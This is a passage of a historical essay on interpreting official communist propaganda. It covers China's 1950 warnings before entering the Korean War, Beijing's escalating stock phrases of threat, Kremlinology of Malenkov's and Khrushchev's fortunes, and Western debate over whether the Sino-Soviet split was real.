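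Zhou gave his public warning on 30 September, at a meeting in Beijing for the republic's first anniversary. Two days later in Hong Kong, the China Mail's *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950) reported his statement that China would not stand idle "should imperialism wantonly invade the territory of its neighbour". By then South Korean troops had crossed the parallel, but American troops had not.

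In the early hours of 3 October, Zhou summoned India's ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. India was one of the few non-communist countries with an embassy in Beijing. In *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (Webb, 1950), James Webb, the acting secretary of state, told American embassies that Washington understood from the meeting that China would send troops to help defend North Korea if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did.

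The Chinese version of the conversation, the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), is vaguer. Zhou's key words were *women yao guan*, roughly "we will take it in hand". In this version, he neither mentions sending troops nor exempts the South Koreans. Panikkar recalled in his memoir, *In Two Chinas* (1955), that he asked about the South Koreans and Zhou said they did not matter. Either the Chinese editors trimmed the text or Panikkar reported an implication as a statement. Both versions contain the threat, but a reader in Washington could not have known how much of the precision in Panikkar's report came from Zhou.

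Panikkar also worried about time, telling Zhou that American troops might cross within twelve hours, while Delhi would need eighteen to receive his telegram and act usefully. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' affair. Washington in fact had several days, because the first American patrols did not cross until 7 October, the day the UN General Assembly endorsed operations in the North. The main force followed on 9 October.

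China's foreign ministry announced the next day that the Chinese people could not "stand idly by". Wilkinson (1950) reported in *The Consul General at Hong Kong (Wilkinson) to the Secretary of State* that the news caused a flurry in Hong Kong's gold market but changed few minds there about a Chinese war. On 12 October the CIA found "no convincing indications" that China intended full-scale intervention. MacArthur told Truman at Wake Island on 15 October that China could get no more than 50,000 to 60,000 men across the Yalu, and that these men, without air cover, would be slaughtered by UN forces.

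The Chinese began crossing in strength four days later, at night. Ovodenko puts the whole force at more than 300,000. Their first battles with the South Koreans and Americans began on 25 October, but in early November they broke off and disappeared into the hills. On 7 November John Davies, a State Department planner, still considered in *Chinese Communist Intervention in Korea* (Davies, 1950) whether Beijing was bluffing, and had sent a token force to frighten the UN into leaving a buffer zone but would withdraw it if the UN stood firm. MacArthur launched what he expected to be his last offensive on 24 November, and the main Chinese attack came the next day.

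### Why officials called it a bluff

Alan Kirk, the American ambassador in Moscow, made the most careful case for scepticism about China's warnings in a telegram of 29 September, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State* (Kirk, 1950). He argued that the logical time for China to fight had been when UN forces were desperately holding the area around Pusan and a mass of Chinese infantry could have decided the war. Beijing had let that chance go and started talking tough only after Inchon, so Kirk thought it was probably hoping to bluff the UN into stopping at the 38th parallel.

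Kirk's argument is good if China wanted to win the war for North Korea, but weak if it wanted to keep American soldiers away from its border, since in August the nearest of them were hundreds of miles from the Yalu. He was using what George called the logic of the situation, but he applied it to the wrong situation. A better one was available to him in Panikkar's report that Chinese leaders believed the United States meant to carry the war into Manchuria and return Chiang Kai-shek, whom they had just defeated in the civil war, to power.

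Many officials also assumed that Moscow would decide whether China entered the war. If so, Soviet behaviour was the best evidence of what China would do, and it was mild. Moscow protested only perfunctorily even when American planes attacked an airfield in the Soviet Far East. The CIA concluded that the Soviet Union did not want a general war and so would not use China to start one. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, thought a Chinese attack would be "sheer madness", because he believed he had already assured Beijing that the United States meant it no harm.

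Washington also distrusted the messenger. It thought India was biased against American policy in Korea, and on 2 October the CIA rejected the warnings India had relayed partly for that reason. Panikkar had a reputation for alarmism and for taking Beijing's side, and Indian History Collective's *Panikkar's 1950 Ordeal* records the nickname "Panicky Panikkar". On 20 September he seemed to agree with the CIA that China was not fighting in Korea, though he warned that a crossing might change this. By the end of the month he was reporting that opinion in Beijing had hardened since mid-September. The shift made him look unreliable to a sceptic, but Chinese policy was in fact changing. Truman wrote in his memoirs that he took the warning for an attempt at blackmail because it arrived just as the UN was about to vote on Korea.

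Officials who distrusted Panikkar could still have checked his message against other reports. After hearing of his claim, the Dutch foreign ministry asked its own chargé in Beijing for a report. He replied that the Communists were thinking of intervening, and that even Chinese intellectuals friendly to the United States thought crossing the parallel would be a grave mistake. Panikkar's claim had prompted the question, so the two reports were not fully independent, but together they were much stronger evidence than a single source repeated. Kirk had both reports and found it "difficult" to accept either, although he ended his telegram by advising prudence.

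The reports of concealment were even more telling. Reports described China clearing villages along the river, and some sources said it was teaching its soldiers to answer in Korean if captured. Each report was uncertain, and several came from Chinese Nationalists who wanted an American war with Beijing. But secrecy was much more likely if China meant to fight than if it was massing troops for show, since it would then have wanted the other side to see them. Wilkinson's theory of planted troops couldn't explain the secrecy.

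A minority of American officials read the signs better. On 3 October the State Department's China office, under Edmund Clubb, wrote that Zhou's threat "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff". U. Alexis Johnson, who worked on Northeast Asia, thought Zhou was probably bluffing, but proposed sending only South Korean troops north to avoid testing the threat. Johnson's memo deserves more credit than it usually gets. Although he misjudged the probability, he recommended the right policy because he considered the consequences of being wrong. Philip Jessup told Acheson on 9 October that Beijing might reasonably fear an invasion of Manchuria. In the early 1980s American officials had to decide whether to take a Soviet fear seriously, and many of them again dismissed it as propaganda.

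### Had Beijing already decided?

Whiting had no access to Chinese archives, so he worked from public statements and what was known of troop movements. He concluded that the warnings were sincere attempts to deter. On this view, China would probably have stayed out if American forces had stayed south of the parallel, and the war with China resulted from a failure of communication.

Chen (1994), in *China's Road to the Korean War*, used Party documents and memoirs that appeared decades later, and found that Mao Zedong was much keener to fight. Beijing began to assemble an army on the Korean border in July. On 5 August Mao ordered it to be ready for battle by the end of the month, a deadline he later moved to the end of September. In Chen's account, Mao wanted a safe frontier, but he also wanted a victory over the United States that would raise China's standing and give new energy to his revolution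 at home. If so, an American halt at the parallel might only have postponed the fighting. The same records refute Kirk's argument from timing, because they show that the army wasn't ready in August.

Mao was inclined to intervene but had not yet decided to. On 1 October, one day after the public warning, Zhou (1950) advised Kim how to save his trapped divisions in *Telegram from Zhou Enlai to Kim Il Sung*. Four divisions should destroy their heavy weapons and slip north in small groups, and four should scatter and fight on as guerrillas in the South. Zhou might have given the same advice even if a Chinese army had been about to march, but it reads more like advice to an ally who would have to manage alone for some time.

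Stalin asked China for troops on the same day. Chinese editors have published a telegram dated 2 October in which Mao agreed. Russian archives hold a message, forwarded by the Soviet ambassador on 3 October, in which Mao declined for the moment because many of his colleagues thought caution necessary. Most historians now believe that Mao never sent the telegram. Zhou therefore delivered his threat to Panikkar within about a day of Mao telling Stalin that China would not send troops for now.

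China's leaders debated entering the war on 4 and 5 October and chose to fight. Mao issued the order on 8 October, then held the troops back on 12 October after Stalin refused immediate air cover. The next day, Mao reported in *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai* (1950) that Politburo members had again agreed unanimously to enter the war, and that the army could begin by attacking "puppet troops", meaning South Koreans.

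The records fit a wavering leadership better than one that had a settled plan or would intervene automatically once a line was crossed, and this changes how Washington should be judged. A spy in Mao's office on 3 October could honestly have reported that China would not intervene. The analysts who said "bluff" were wrong about what would happen, but China did make the threat before deciding to carry it out.

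It also suggests that heeding the warning might have worked, though only for a few days. The doubters in Beijing argued that China was poor, exhausted by civil war and badly armed, and an American halt before 7 October would have given them their best argument. After that, Washington could probably have hoped only for delay. On 14 October Mao told Zhou that his troops would dig in north of Pyongyang and Wonsan, across the narrow waist of the peninsula, and would not attack for six months if the enemy came no further. He meant to attack once his troops were better equipped. If UN forces had stopped at the waist, they might have gained a winter in which to negotiate. Even if war was certain, MacArthur could have met it in prepared positions rather than with his columns strung out along mountain roads near the Yalu.

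The experience made later readers less sure that they could dismiss Zhou's warnings. When he issued another statement in February 1951, Penfield (1951) reported from London that British officials took it for propaganda but were uneasily aware that Zhou "may really mean what he says", this time about Indochina. China armed and advised the Vietnamese communists but never sent combat troops to fight the French.

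### The ladder of warnings

Godwin and Miller call the warnings of 1950 a rudimentary form of a practice that Beijing refined in later crises. Besides ranking the speakers, their study lists nine groups of stock phrases in rough order of menace. The list starts with the charge that an opponent is "playing with fire" and ends with the promise to counterattack if attacked. They compiled dated chronologies for two border wars, with India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979, which make it possible to see how long before the fighting each phrase first appeared:

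| Phrase in an official statement or *People's Daily* editorial | India: first use, and days before the attack | Vietnam: first use, and days before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Do not mistake our restraint for weakness | 2 November 1961 (352) | 7 November 1978 (102) |
| Do not "turn a deaf ear" | 13 July 1962 (99) | 10 November 1978 (99) |
| Our patience or forbearance has limits | 22 September 1962 (28) | 13 December 1978 (66) |
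| Do not say later that we gave no warning | 22 September 1962 (28) | 25 December 1978 (54) |
| We have no choice but to strike back | 20 October 1962 (0) | 17 February 1979 (0) |

The order is the same in both columns, which is impressive for crises sixteen years apart. The matching 99 days are a coincidence, and they show how a reader comparing only two cases can find a pattern that means nothing. Godwin and Miller put "cannot stand idly by" in the same group as "turn a deaf ear", the third of nine levels of warning. China went to war from that level in 1950, when Zhou used a version of "cannot stand idly by" only 19 days before Chinese troops crossed the Yalu.

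In October 1991, President Yang Shangkun used the same phrase about supporters of independence for Taiwan and added that those who play with fire will perish by it, but no fighting followed. The warnings also do not always escalate in order. "Playing with fire" is the mildest phrase on the list, but Beijing first used it against India on 6 October 1962, two weeks after telling Delhi that it could not complain that it had not been warned.

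Beijing could still be bargaining as its warnings escalated. In the eight months before China attacked India in 1962, its foreign ministry proposed border talks at least five times, the last on 3 October. In 1999 China's warnings to Taiwan became sharper and more authoritative than in any other crisis since the Cold War, with six commentator articles in the *People's Daily* between 7 and 16 September. The warnings subsided after President Clinton assured Jiang Zemin on 11 September that American policy on Taiwan had not changed and an attempt to seat Taiwan at the UN failed. An analyst who read the peak of the campaign as a decision for war would have mistaken successful bargaining for preparation to attack.

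Godwin and Miller arranged the phrases knowing how each crisis ended, and George's scoring of the wartime analysts has the same weakness. The ladder is still useful because analysts can use it to judge what to expect next. If the *People's Daily* had stopped its warnings or returned to milder phrases after 10 November 1978, that would have been evidence that Beijing was reconsidering.

### Strong words for an audience at home

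The phrase in the fourth row appeared again on 29 May 2019, two weeks after the United States restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. A *People's Daily* article hinted that China might cut off American supplies of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons, and ended the threat with "Don't say we didn't warn you." Foreign reporters pointed out that the newspaper had used the expression before the war with Vietnam. China imposed no ban that year, but in April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in response to new American tariffs.

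Anyone who judged the 2019 article by its words alone would have been badly misled. Godwin and Miller's advice to watch the rank works better, since the article was only a commentary signed with a pen name. But the ladder of warnings describes threats of force, which need months of visible preparation, while a trade ministry can restrict exports overnight. In April 2025 the licensing rules appeared two days after the tariffs, without a long series of escalating warnings, so a lack of such warnings is weak reassurance in economic disputes.

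A government may also make empty threats to please its own citizens. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe tested this in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). They gave Chinese citizens accounts of territorial disputes, one hypothetical and one based on recent events, varied what the government had said, and asked how well it had performed. People approved of the government less when it explicitly threatened force and then did nothing, but they approved of it more when it made a vague threat and did nothing than when it had not talked tough. Approval also rose when the government justified restraint now by promising success later.

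Explicit threats therefore make it somewhat harder for Beijing to back down, while bluster wins it approval at home. Fiercely worded but unspecific warnings should be common and should lead to action less often than their tone suggests. The rare-earth article fits this pattern, since it gave no date and set no condition. Zhou's speech of 30 September 1950 was also unspecific, yet China did enter the war. He kept the explicit condition for a private meeting with a foreign ambassador, where the Chinese public could not hold him to it, and he meant it at least as much as the speech. Weiss and Dafoe measured approval in surveys seven decades later, under leaders who worry about online nationalism in a way that Mao never had to, so their results are a better guide to threats today than to those of 1950.

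The political scientist Frances Yaping Wang has studied whole media campaigns, most fully in *The Art of State Persuasion* (2024). She argues that Beijing starts a campaign when public opinion doesn't match its intentions. The campaign is meant to mobilise people if leaders want to be tougher than the public does, as before the attack on Vietnam in 1979, and to calm them if the public is angrier than the leaders. Both kinds can sound ferocious, because editors have to agree with angry readers before they can calm them. In July 2016, when an international tribunal rejected China's claims in the South China Sea, Chinese media attacked the ruling day after day. But when crowds picketed KFC restaurants in protest, state outlets told them that this was not patriotism, which a government preparing its people for a fight would have had little reason to do.

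The amount of propaganda in state media is not, on its own, a reliable guide to a government's intentions, as American observers found in October 1950. On 2 October the CIA noticed that Chinese media had resumed their attacks on the American "paper tiger" and were preparing people for a possible confrontation. Five days later Wilkinson thought the propaganda had decreased, and took this as a sign that China would stay out of the war. The "Resist America, Aid Korea" campaign filled the newspapers only in November, when Chinese troops had been in Korea for about two weeks.

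## Power struggles and the Sino-Soviet split in the communist press

In 1950 Zhou Enlai named the country he was warning, but communist leaders who quarrelled with one another could seldom name their opponents. The Soviet party had banned factions in 1921, and a politician who openly sought support against his colleagues risked expulsion or, under Stalin, death. He still needed allies among the officials who ran the provinces, the ministries and the army. Those officials read the newspapers every morning, and they could learn who was rising from small changes in the papers without any leader admitting to a fight.

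The word Kremlinology was in print by 21 December 1953, when it appeared in a *New Leader* article quoted in *Kremlinology antedate* (Mandel, 2021). Its writer already suspected antagonism between two of Stalin's heirs, the premier Georgy Malenkov and the party secretary Nikita Khrushchev.

### Names, photographs and formulas

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. Five days later *Pravda*, the party's newspaper, published a photograph of Malenkov with Stalin and Mao, made by cropping everyone else out of a group picture. CIA's *From the January Plenum to the July Plenum (1955)* (1958), a secret study of Malenkov's fall, treats the picture as part of an apparent effort to build him up as the new ruler. But on 21 March the press announced that Malenkov had given up his place in the party secretariat, which left Khrushchev as its senior member.

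The order in which newspapers listed the leaders was another clue. Malenkov's name came first until June 1954, when the newspapers switched to alphabetical order. Malenkov lost his precedence, but Khrushchev gained nothing from the change because his name comes near the end in the Russian alphabet.

A missing name could matter more than the order of the names. On 28 June 1953 the papers' list of leaders who had gone to the opera the night before omitted Lavrenty Beria, the head of the police. The regime announced his arrest on 10 July, so foreign readers had a clue twelve days early, although his colleagues had seized him before the performance.

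Analysts also compared a leader's statements with his earlier ones. In March 1954 Malenkov told voters that another world war could mean the end of world civilisation. In April he said it would mean the end of capitalism. The second version was orthodox, and a careful reader could guess that his colleagues had made him correct himself.

All these clues can have innocent explanations. A minister can miss an opera because he has a cold, and a photo editor can be too eager to please. The clues were informative only because editors normally kept to a fixed routine, as was true of the silences in German propaganda.

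### Consumer goods against heavy industry

In August 1953 Malenkov announced the New Course, a programme that promised a sharp rise in food and consumer goods within two or three years. By late 1954 it was in trouble. The official slogans for the November anniversary of the revolution left out the promise of abundant food, which had appeared the year before and again in May.

On 21 December, Stalin's birthday, *Pravda* and the government's newspaper, *Izvestia*, published articles that disagreed. In *Pravda*, V. Kruzhkov, the head of the party's propaganda department, put heavy industry above everything else and left out the usual promises to consumers. In *Izvestia*, F. Konstantinov acknowledged heavy industry, then wrote about providing more consumer goods. Malenkov ran the government and Khrushchev ran the party, so each man may have been arguing through his own newspaper.

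The CIA study accepts that the difference was meaningful but doubts that the two papers were knowingly at odds. The journal *Problems of Economics*, which had printed an article by one of the economists the party later condemned, did not appear for two months and then apologised in its March 1955 issue. *Izvestia* never apologised, and Konstantinov prospered, taking over Kruzhkov's old job by the autumn of 1955. *Izvestia* may have been printing the line still in force when a new one had reached only *Pravda*.

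Two newspapers can differ because their editors have different tastes, because one paper's editors have not heard about a change, or because their patrons disagree. If the patrons disagree, the difference should last for weeks or recur, and it should follow what each institution stands to gain or lose in money and power. Somebody should also be punished for backing the losing side. On consumer goods, the economists were punished and *Izvestia* was not. The evidence for a dispute over policy is therefore good, but the evidence that Malenkov used *Izvestia* to fight it is thin. The same tests apply to rivalry among Chinese agencies over chips.

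The budget is a useful check on how much was at stake. Heavy industry was to receive 55 percent of state investment in the 1953 plan, 53 percent in 1954 and 56 percent in 1955. The share of light, food and local industry rose from 5 percent to 8.5 percent, then fell to about 7 percent. These shifts mattered a good deal to light industry but were modest compared with the rhetoric. Malenkov himself called heavy industry the "foundation of foundations" when he launched the New Course, and Khrushchev used the same words in April 1954 while promising more consumer goods.

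The open attack came in *Pravda* on 24 January 1955. In *The Party General Line and Vulgarizers of Marxism*, its editor, Shepilov (1955), accused unnamed "economists" of wanting light industry to grow as fast as heavy industry or faster. He compared their ideas to Nikolai Bukharin's, whom Stalin had executed in 1938, but did not mention Malenkov. Malenkov resigned as premier on 8 February, pleading inexperience, and Khrushchev nominated Nikolai Bulganin to succeed him.

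On the day of Shepilov's article, the Moscow papers reported in two sentences on their back pages that Anastas Mikoyan had resigned as trade minister. Time's *The Meaning of Justice* read the resignation as an attack on Mikoyan, whose ministry had been mainly responsible for the consumer programme. The inference was reasonable, but on 28 February Mikoyan became a first deputy premier.

Observers disagreed about why Malenkov had fallen. The historian Isaac Deutscher (1955) described a real argument in which Malenkov's side held that heavy industry was now strong enough for the country to rest from forced industrialisation. An earlier CIA study recorded a rival theory that the regime needed a scapegoat for the failure of the consumer programme or of agriculture.

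The party's secret decree of 31 January 1955 is now public in the Wilson Center's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955). It accuses Malenkov of harmfully contrasting heavy and light industry and of making the remark about the end of civilisation. Close readers of the press could have found both charges, but could hardly have found the others, which take up more of the decree. The party also accused him of having been Beria's tool, sharing moral responsibility for a murderous purge in Leningrad, supporting Beria's 1953 proposal to give up socialism in East Germany, and trying to lead the party's Presidium, its highest body, as well as the government.

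Khrushchev's speech introducing the decree suggests that rivalry mattered at least as much as heavy industry. He complained that peasants were thanking Malenkov for tax cuts that the party had decided on. He also joked that some people would now say "goodbye boots", but assured his audience that the party still wanted consumer goods. The winners wrote the decree, so it is better evidence of the charges they thought would persuade other officials than of their own motives. In 1958, CIA analysts who had not seen the decree described whether policy or ambition came first as a chicken-and-egg problem.

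### Myron Rush and the capital letter

Myron Rush, who had worked for the CIA before he joined the RAND Corporation, thought Malenkov's fall need not have surprised anyone. He argued that the contenders had left traces of their struggle in published texts because they had to reach the officials whose support they wanted. Rush called these traces esoteric communications and dated the habit to the years when the Bolsheviks wrote to evade the tsar's censors.

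Rush's best-known case began with a telegram that Soviet newspapers published on 3 November 1955. In it, the New Zealand politician Keith Holyoake mistakenly addressed Khrushchev as "general secretary", Stalin's old title. Khrushchev was only "first secretary". Rush wanted to know why Soviet editors had printed the mistake when they could easily have corrected the title or left the telegram out.

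In *A Neglected Source of Evidence*, Rush explains his hypothesis that Khrushchev wanted Stalin's office and powers. If so, Stalin's old title of general secretary should have been a sensitive subject since his death, and Khrushchev's own title even more so. Rush found that Stalin's obituaries did not mention the old title. Soviet newspapers had not used it in the two and a half years before the telegram, and reference works disagreed about whether Stalin had still held it when he died. A few weeks after the telegram, the party journal *Kommunist* mentioned it again. Rush also found that in May 1955 *Pravda* had begun to print Khrushchev's title with a capital letter, as "First secretary".

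Rush admitted that the gap between his evidence, a capital letter, and his conclusion could hardly be greater. But the Central Committee, which had elected a "first secretary" in 1953, elected a "First secretary" in 1956. In June 1957 Khrushchev defeated a majority of the Presidium that had tried to remove him, and in March 1958 he became premier as well. He put his party title before his government title, reversing the order Stalin and Malenkov had used.

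The method's strength is that Rush decided where to look before he knew what he would find. If the newspapers had kept using Stalin's title freely after his death, that would have been evidence against the hypothesis. But Rush does not say how many other titles, lists and photographs he checked without finding anything. His discoveries were also not independent, since one decision to avoid the subject could explain several of them.

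He also argued that an analyst who rejected his explanation of the capital letter should offer another or become less confident in their own view. This asks too much if the other explanation has to be political, because newspapers often change their typography for mundane reasons. It would have helped to know how often *Pravda* changed the capitals in other officials' titles. Still, it is hard to believe that a copy editor would change the party leader's title on a whim.

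Rush saw both the growth and the limits of Khrushchev's power. *Khrushchev and the Stalin Succession* (Rush, 1957) found that power had spread beyond the small circle at the top since Stalin's death. The crisis of June 1957 bore this out when the much larger Central Committee saved Khrushchev from the Presidium. *Khrushchev's Limited Dictatorship* (Rush, 1962) added that Khrushchev still had to justify his policies to that committee and could not deter opposition as Stalin had.

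On 14 October 1964 the Central Committee removed Khrushchev, which astonished the outside world. A week later, CIA's *The President's Intelligence Review* (1964) could say little with confidence about the consequences and advised that "all bets should still be hedged". At the end of December, CIA's *The Soviet Political Scene* (1964) was still reviewing the evidence about why he had fallen.

Rush's own theory helps explain the failure. Leaders put hidden messages in the press when they need to win over people they can't safely talk to. Leonid Brezhnev and his fellow plotters could talk privately to the people they needed, and they had the head of the security police on their side. A hint in *Pravda* would have won them no supporters and might have warned Khrushchev, who was on holiday by the Black Sea. A calm press is therefore poor evidence that leaders are united. Torigian (2022), in *'You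 Don't Know Khrushchev Well'*, finds that political scientists and historians long showed little interest in the episode.

### Quarrelling by proxy

The Soviet and Chinese parties could not keep their dispute among a few leaders, because each wanted the support of the other communist parties. In November 1960, 81 parties sent delegations to a conference in Moscow, and officials from Italy to Vietnam had to learn what the argument was about. The alliance still required both sides to profess unity in public, so for several years they attacked others instead of each other.

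Yugoslavia was the obvious target for the Chinese. Stalin had expelled it from the communist bloc in 1948 because its leader, Josip Broz Tito, would not take orders. Foreign Languages Press' *Documents of the Communist Party of China* (2022) includes six Chinese polemics against Yugoslav "revisionism" from May and June 1958 alone. Not all of these were attacks on Moscow, which was criticising Tito at the same time. Chen Boda's *Yugoslav Revisionism* (1958), for example, still praised the socialist camp "headed by the Soviet Union". An attack on Tito was evidence of a quarrel with Khrushchev only when the accusations fitted Khrushchev better than Tito.

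They did so in Hongqi's *Long Live Leninism* (1960). *Hongqi*, or *Red Flag*, was the Central Committee's theory journal and the forerunner of *Qiushi*, so the article carried great authority. It appeared on 16 April 1960, just before the ninetieth anniversary of Lenin's birth, and the only living communist it criticised by name was Tito. To find the real target, a reader could ask who else held the views it condemned:

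| View the article condemned | Khrushchev's version |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons have made Lenin's teaching on war out of date | He told the party congress of 1956 that war was no longer inevitable |
| Communists can count on taking power peacefully | He told the same congress that some countries might reach socialism through parliament |
| Imperialist leaders have come to want peace | He praised President Eisenhower's wish for peace after visiting the United States in September 1959 |

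Tito held similar views, so the table alone does not show whether China was criticising him or Khrushchev. The date suggests Khrushchev, because he was due to meet Western leaders at a summit in Paris in May and Tito was not. China published two more long texts with similar arguments on 22 April. That day in Moscow, Otto Kuusinen of the Soviet leadership used an anniversary speech to defend peaceful coexistence and criticise "dogmatic" positions. If China had been arguing only with Tito, the Soviet leadership would have had little reason to answer.

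Many observers still doubted it, according to Harold Ford's *The CIA and Double Demonology*. Ford was a CIA officer who worked on the question, and his history is the fullest account of who believed what. On 28 April, CIA director Allen Dulles told the National Security Council that the dispute was over whether war was inevitable, whether the West was preparing for it, and whether peaceful coexistence was possible. On 10 May, Abbot Smith of the agency's estimates office described China's disagreement with Soviet policy as the "bitterest and most fundamental" so far. Bo Yibo, a senior Chinese official, confirmed in memoirs published decades later that the article had targeted the Soviet Union.

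Moscow criticized Albania as a stand-in for China. Albania had fewer than two million people, and its leaders revered Stalin and had sided with Beijing. In October 1961 Khrushchev denounced them at the Soviet party's 22nd congress. Less than a day later, the Chinese released a speech in which one of their delegates called China's friendship with Albania unbreakable. She had given it several days earlier at a women's congress in Tirana. Zhou Enlai, who led the Chinese delegation in Moscow, objected to the public attack, laid a wreath at Stalin's tomb and went home early. *The Ideas of Marxism-Leninism Will Triumph on the Revisionism* (Party of Labour of Albania, 1962) attacked Khrushchev by name, which the Chinese would not yet do.

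The substitutes were less necessary by 1963. The Soviet and Chinese parties exchanged letters on the general line of world communism in February and March, and the letters became increasingly public and hostile. On 18 July the CIA issued a memorandum titled *Implications of the Sino-Soviet Rupture for the US*.

### What American analysts concluded, and when

The Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS), the successor of the wartime monitoring service, was by now part of the CIA. Its analysts and those of the agency's Foreign Documents Division noticed differences between Soviet and Chinese propaganda while the two countries were allies in the Korean War. In 1956 the CIA also set up a Sino-Soviet Studies Group. It named its main series of papers after Esau, the brother in the Bible who lost his birthright. The official view appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, which the various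 American intelligence agencies had to agree on:

| Date | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| April 1952 | FBIS and Foreign Documents Division | Propaganda differs over Soviet aid for the war in Korea and China's standing in the bloc |
| November 1954 | FBIS | "Conflict" over policy in the Far East, not entirely resolved |
| March 1957 | National estimate | Conflicts of interest are probable, but harm to the alliance is "highly unlikely" |
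| July 1959 | National estimate | Interests are harder to reconcile, but neither side has a "feasible alternative" to the alliance |
| August 1960 | National estimate | Discord has risen sharply, but cohesion will stay stronger for the next five years |
| December 1960 | National estimate | The two sides are unlikely to resolve their fundamental differences |
| February 1962 | National estimate | The chance of avoiding a split that year is no better than even |

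Ford drafted the August 1960 estimate and says senior colleagues insisted on watering it down. The estimate appeared while Soviet experts were packing to leave China. Ford found that analysts who knew the history of Chinese and Russian clashes took the polemics seriously, while several specialists in communist theory did not. One group of senior experts told him and his allies that they had "19th-century minds" for thinking national interests could divide two communist states.

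Ford was one of the heroes of his own account. The papers of 1952 to 1954 found friction but did not predict a break, and an analyst who reports friction every year will eventually be right. ChinaTalk's *Heretics in the CIA* recounts that in 1955 Allen Whiting, whose study of the Korean warnings later became famous, listed several disagreements but judged them too distant from the centre of Chinese policy to threaten the alliance. That was a fair judgement in 1955, but the estimates of 1959 and August 1960 are harder to defend, because by then the two sides were arguing over war, nuclear weapons and the right to define communism.

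The public learned of this work mainly from Donald Zagoria, who left the government in 1961. His book *Sino-Soviet Conflict, 1956-1961* (1962) traced the dispute from one Soviet party congress to another and drew heavily on what he and his colleagues in the studies group had found. He was right about the conflict, though not about every episode in it. In a 1961 article, he argued that Beijing had disapproved of Khrushchev's mild response to the Middle East crisis of July 1958, when American and British troops landed in Lebanon and Jordan after a coup in Iraq. A reviewer in the CIA's journal checked his evidence.

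The review *A Sharp Look at SinoSovietology* shows how a good analyst can read too much into a text. Zagoria wrote that *People's Daily* editorials had failed to endorse Khrushchev's call for a summit, but one of 22 July had praised it as "a new, effective measure". Another had welcomed his acceptance of a meeting in the UN Security Council, where Chiang Kai-shek's government held China's seat. Zagoria also dated Khrushchev's trip to Beijing ten days too early, so Chinese pressure could seem to explain a change in Soviet policy. He quoted an August editorial against "soft-hearted advocates of peace" but left out the next passage, which counted the Middle East among the successes of Soviet firmness.

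China and the Soviet Union did quarrel furiously that July, over Soviet proposals for a joint submarine fleet. On the 22nd, Mao told the Soviet ambassador that the Russians had never had faith in the Chinese people. Neither country's newspapers mentioned the proposals. Zagoria had sensed the tension but attributed it to the subject the papers were covering.

The same problem affects larger claims about what caused the split. Much of the published argument concerned Lenin. Gregory Clark, a former Australian diplomat, objects that Western readers took the ideology too literally. He thinks it hid a dispute over Khrushchev's détente with the West and his retreat from nuclear promises to China. Ford had argued in the early 1960s that nuclear weapons were central, though he also gave weight to ideology and the contest for authority. Radio Moscow admitted in July 1964 that the Chinese had tried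 hard to get the atomic bomb from the Soviet Union and been refused. Both sides therefore had a practical grievance they could not easily discuss in print while they still claimed to be allies.

### The theory that the split was staged

Vice President Richard Nixon asked in December 1959 whether Khrushchev might be building up an appearance of differences with China. The question was sensible because nearly all the evidence came from texts that the two governments had chosen to publish, knowing that Americans read them. Richard Bissell of the CIA assured the council that the strains were "genuine and not a fabrication".

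Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961, said that the power struggles and the Sino-Soviet split were fabricated. The KGB had set up a disinformation department in 1959, and he believed that the bloc had adopted a long-term plan to deceive the West by staging quarrels with Yugoslavia, Albania and China. In his account, the West would relax, and each communist power could win concessions by posing as the other's enemy. There was a precedent in the Trust, a fake monarchist underground that the Soviet secret police ran in the 1920s and that fooled émigrés and Western intelligence services for years. Golitsyn could also use the Kremlinologists' success against them by arguing that once Rush and others had published their methods, Moscow knew exactly which hints to plant.

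James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, believed him. His job was to assume that the KGB could deceive people, and he had personal reasons to distrust appearances, since his friend Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer, had turned out to be a Soviet agent. Most of the other believers worked on Angleton's staff. Their view remained a minority one in the agency but lasted for some years after 1963.

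The two governments' actions are the best evidence against the theory. In July 1960 Moscow ordered its experts home from China within the month. By Beijing's count, 1,390 of them left, and Moscow cancelled 343 contracts. They left half-built factories in a country that was already starving. In 1961 the Soviet Union also lost its only Mediterranean submarine base, at Vlorë in Albania. China had little to spare, yet it gave more than 555 million rubles to support Albania's five-year plan for 1961 to 1965, according to China Hands' *Beyond Stalinist Solidarity* (2026). In Fearon's terms these were sunk costs, and a mere show of hostility would not have required them.

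Secret evidence also suggested that the split was real. In 1960 the CIA and friendly services obtained many of the angry letters that the Soviet and Chinese parties were sending to other communist parties, and an 84-page Soviet directive that threatened to cut aid to China. To fake the split, Moscow and Beijing would also have had to deceive most of their own allies and divide the movement they both claimed to lead.

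Someone who believes the split was staged can answer that a deception on this scale would include real sacrifices and forged secrets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst in early 1960 puts the odds of a staged split at 1 to 4. If the withdrawal of the experts has a probability of 0.1 under a staged split and 0.5 under a real one, the odds fall to 1 to 20. The believer replies that deceivers would have been just as likely to withdraw them, which raises the 0.1 to 0.5 and leaves the odds at 1 to 4. If he does the same with every later event, no evidence will change his mind.

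The trick is flawed because the same believer would have taken it as a sign of secret friendship if the experts had stayed in China. The probabilities that they would leave and that they would stay must add up to 1, so he can't claim to have expected both. A fair test would have required Golitsyn to say in advance what two governments staging a quarrel would never do.

Between March and May 1969, Soviet and Chinese troops fought nine series of clashes along their border, and men died on both sides. Ford writes that this convinced all but a few of the remaining doubters that the split was real. The theory that it was staged had also lost most of its practical meaning, because two states that withdraw their aid and kill each other's soldiers suffer the damage of a split whatever they privately intend. Nixon, who had once asked whether the quarrel was an act, was now president and had begun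 looking for ways to exploit it.

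## Khrushchev's missile boasts

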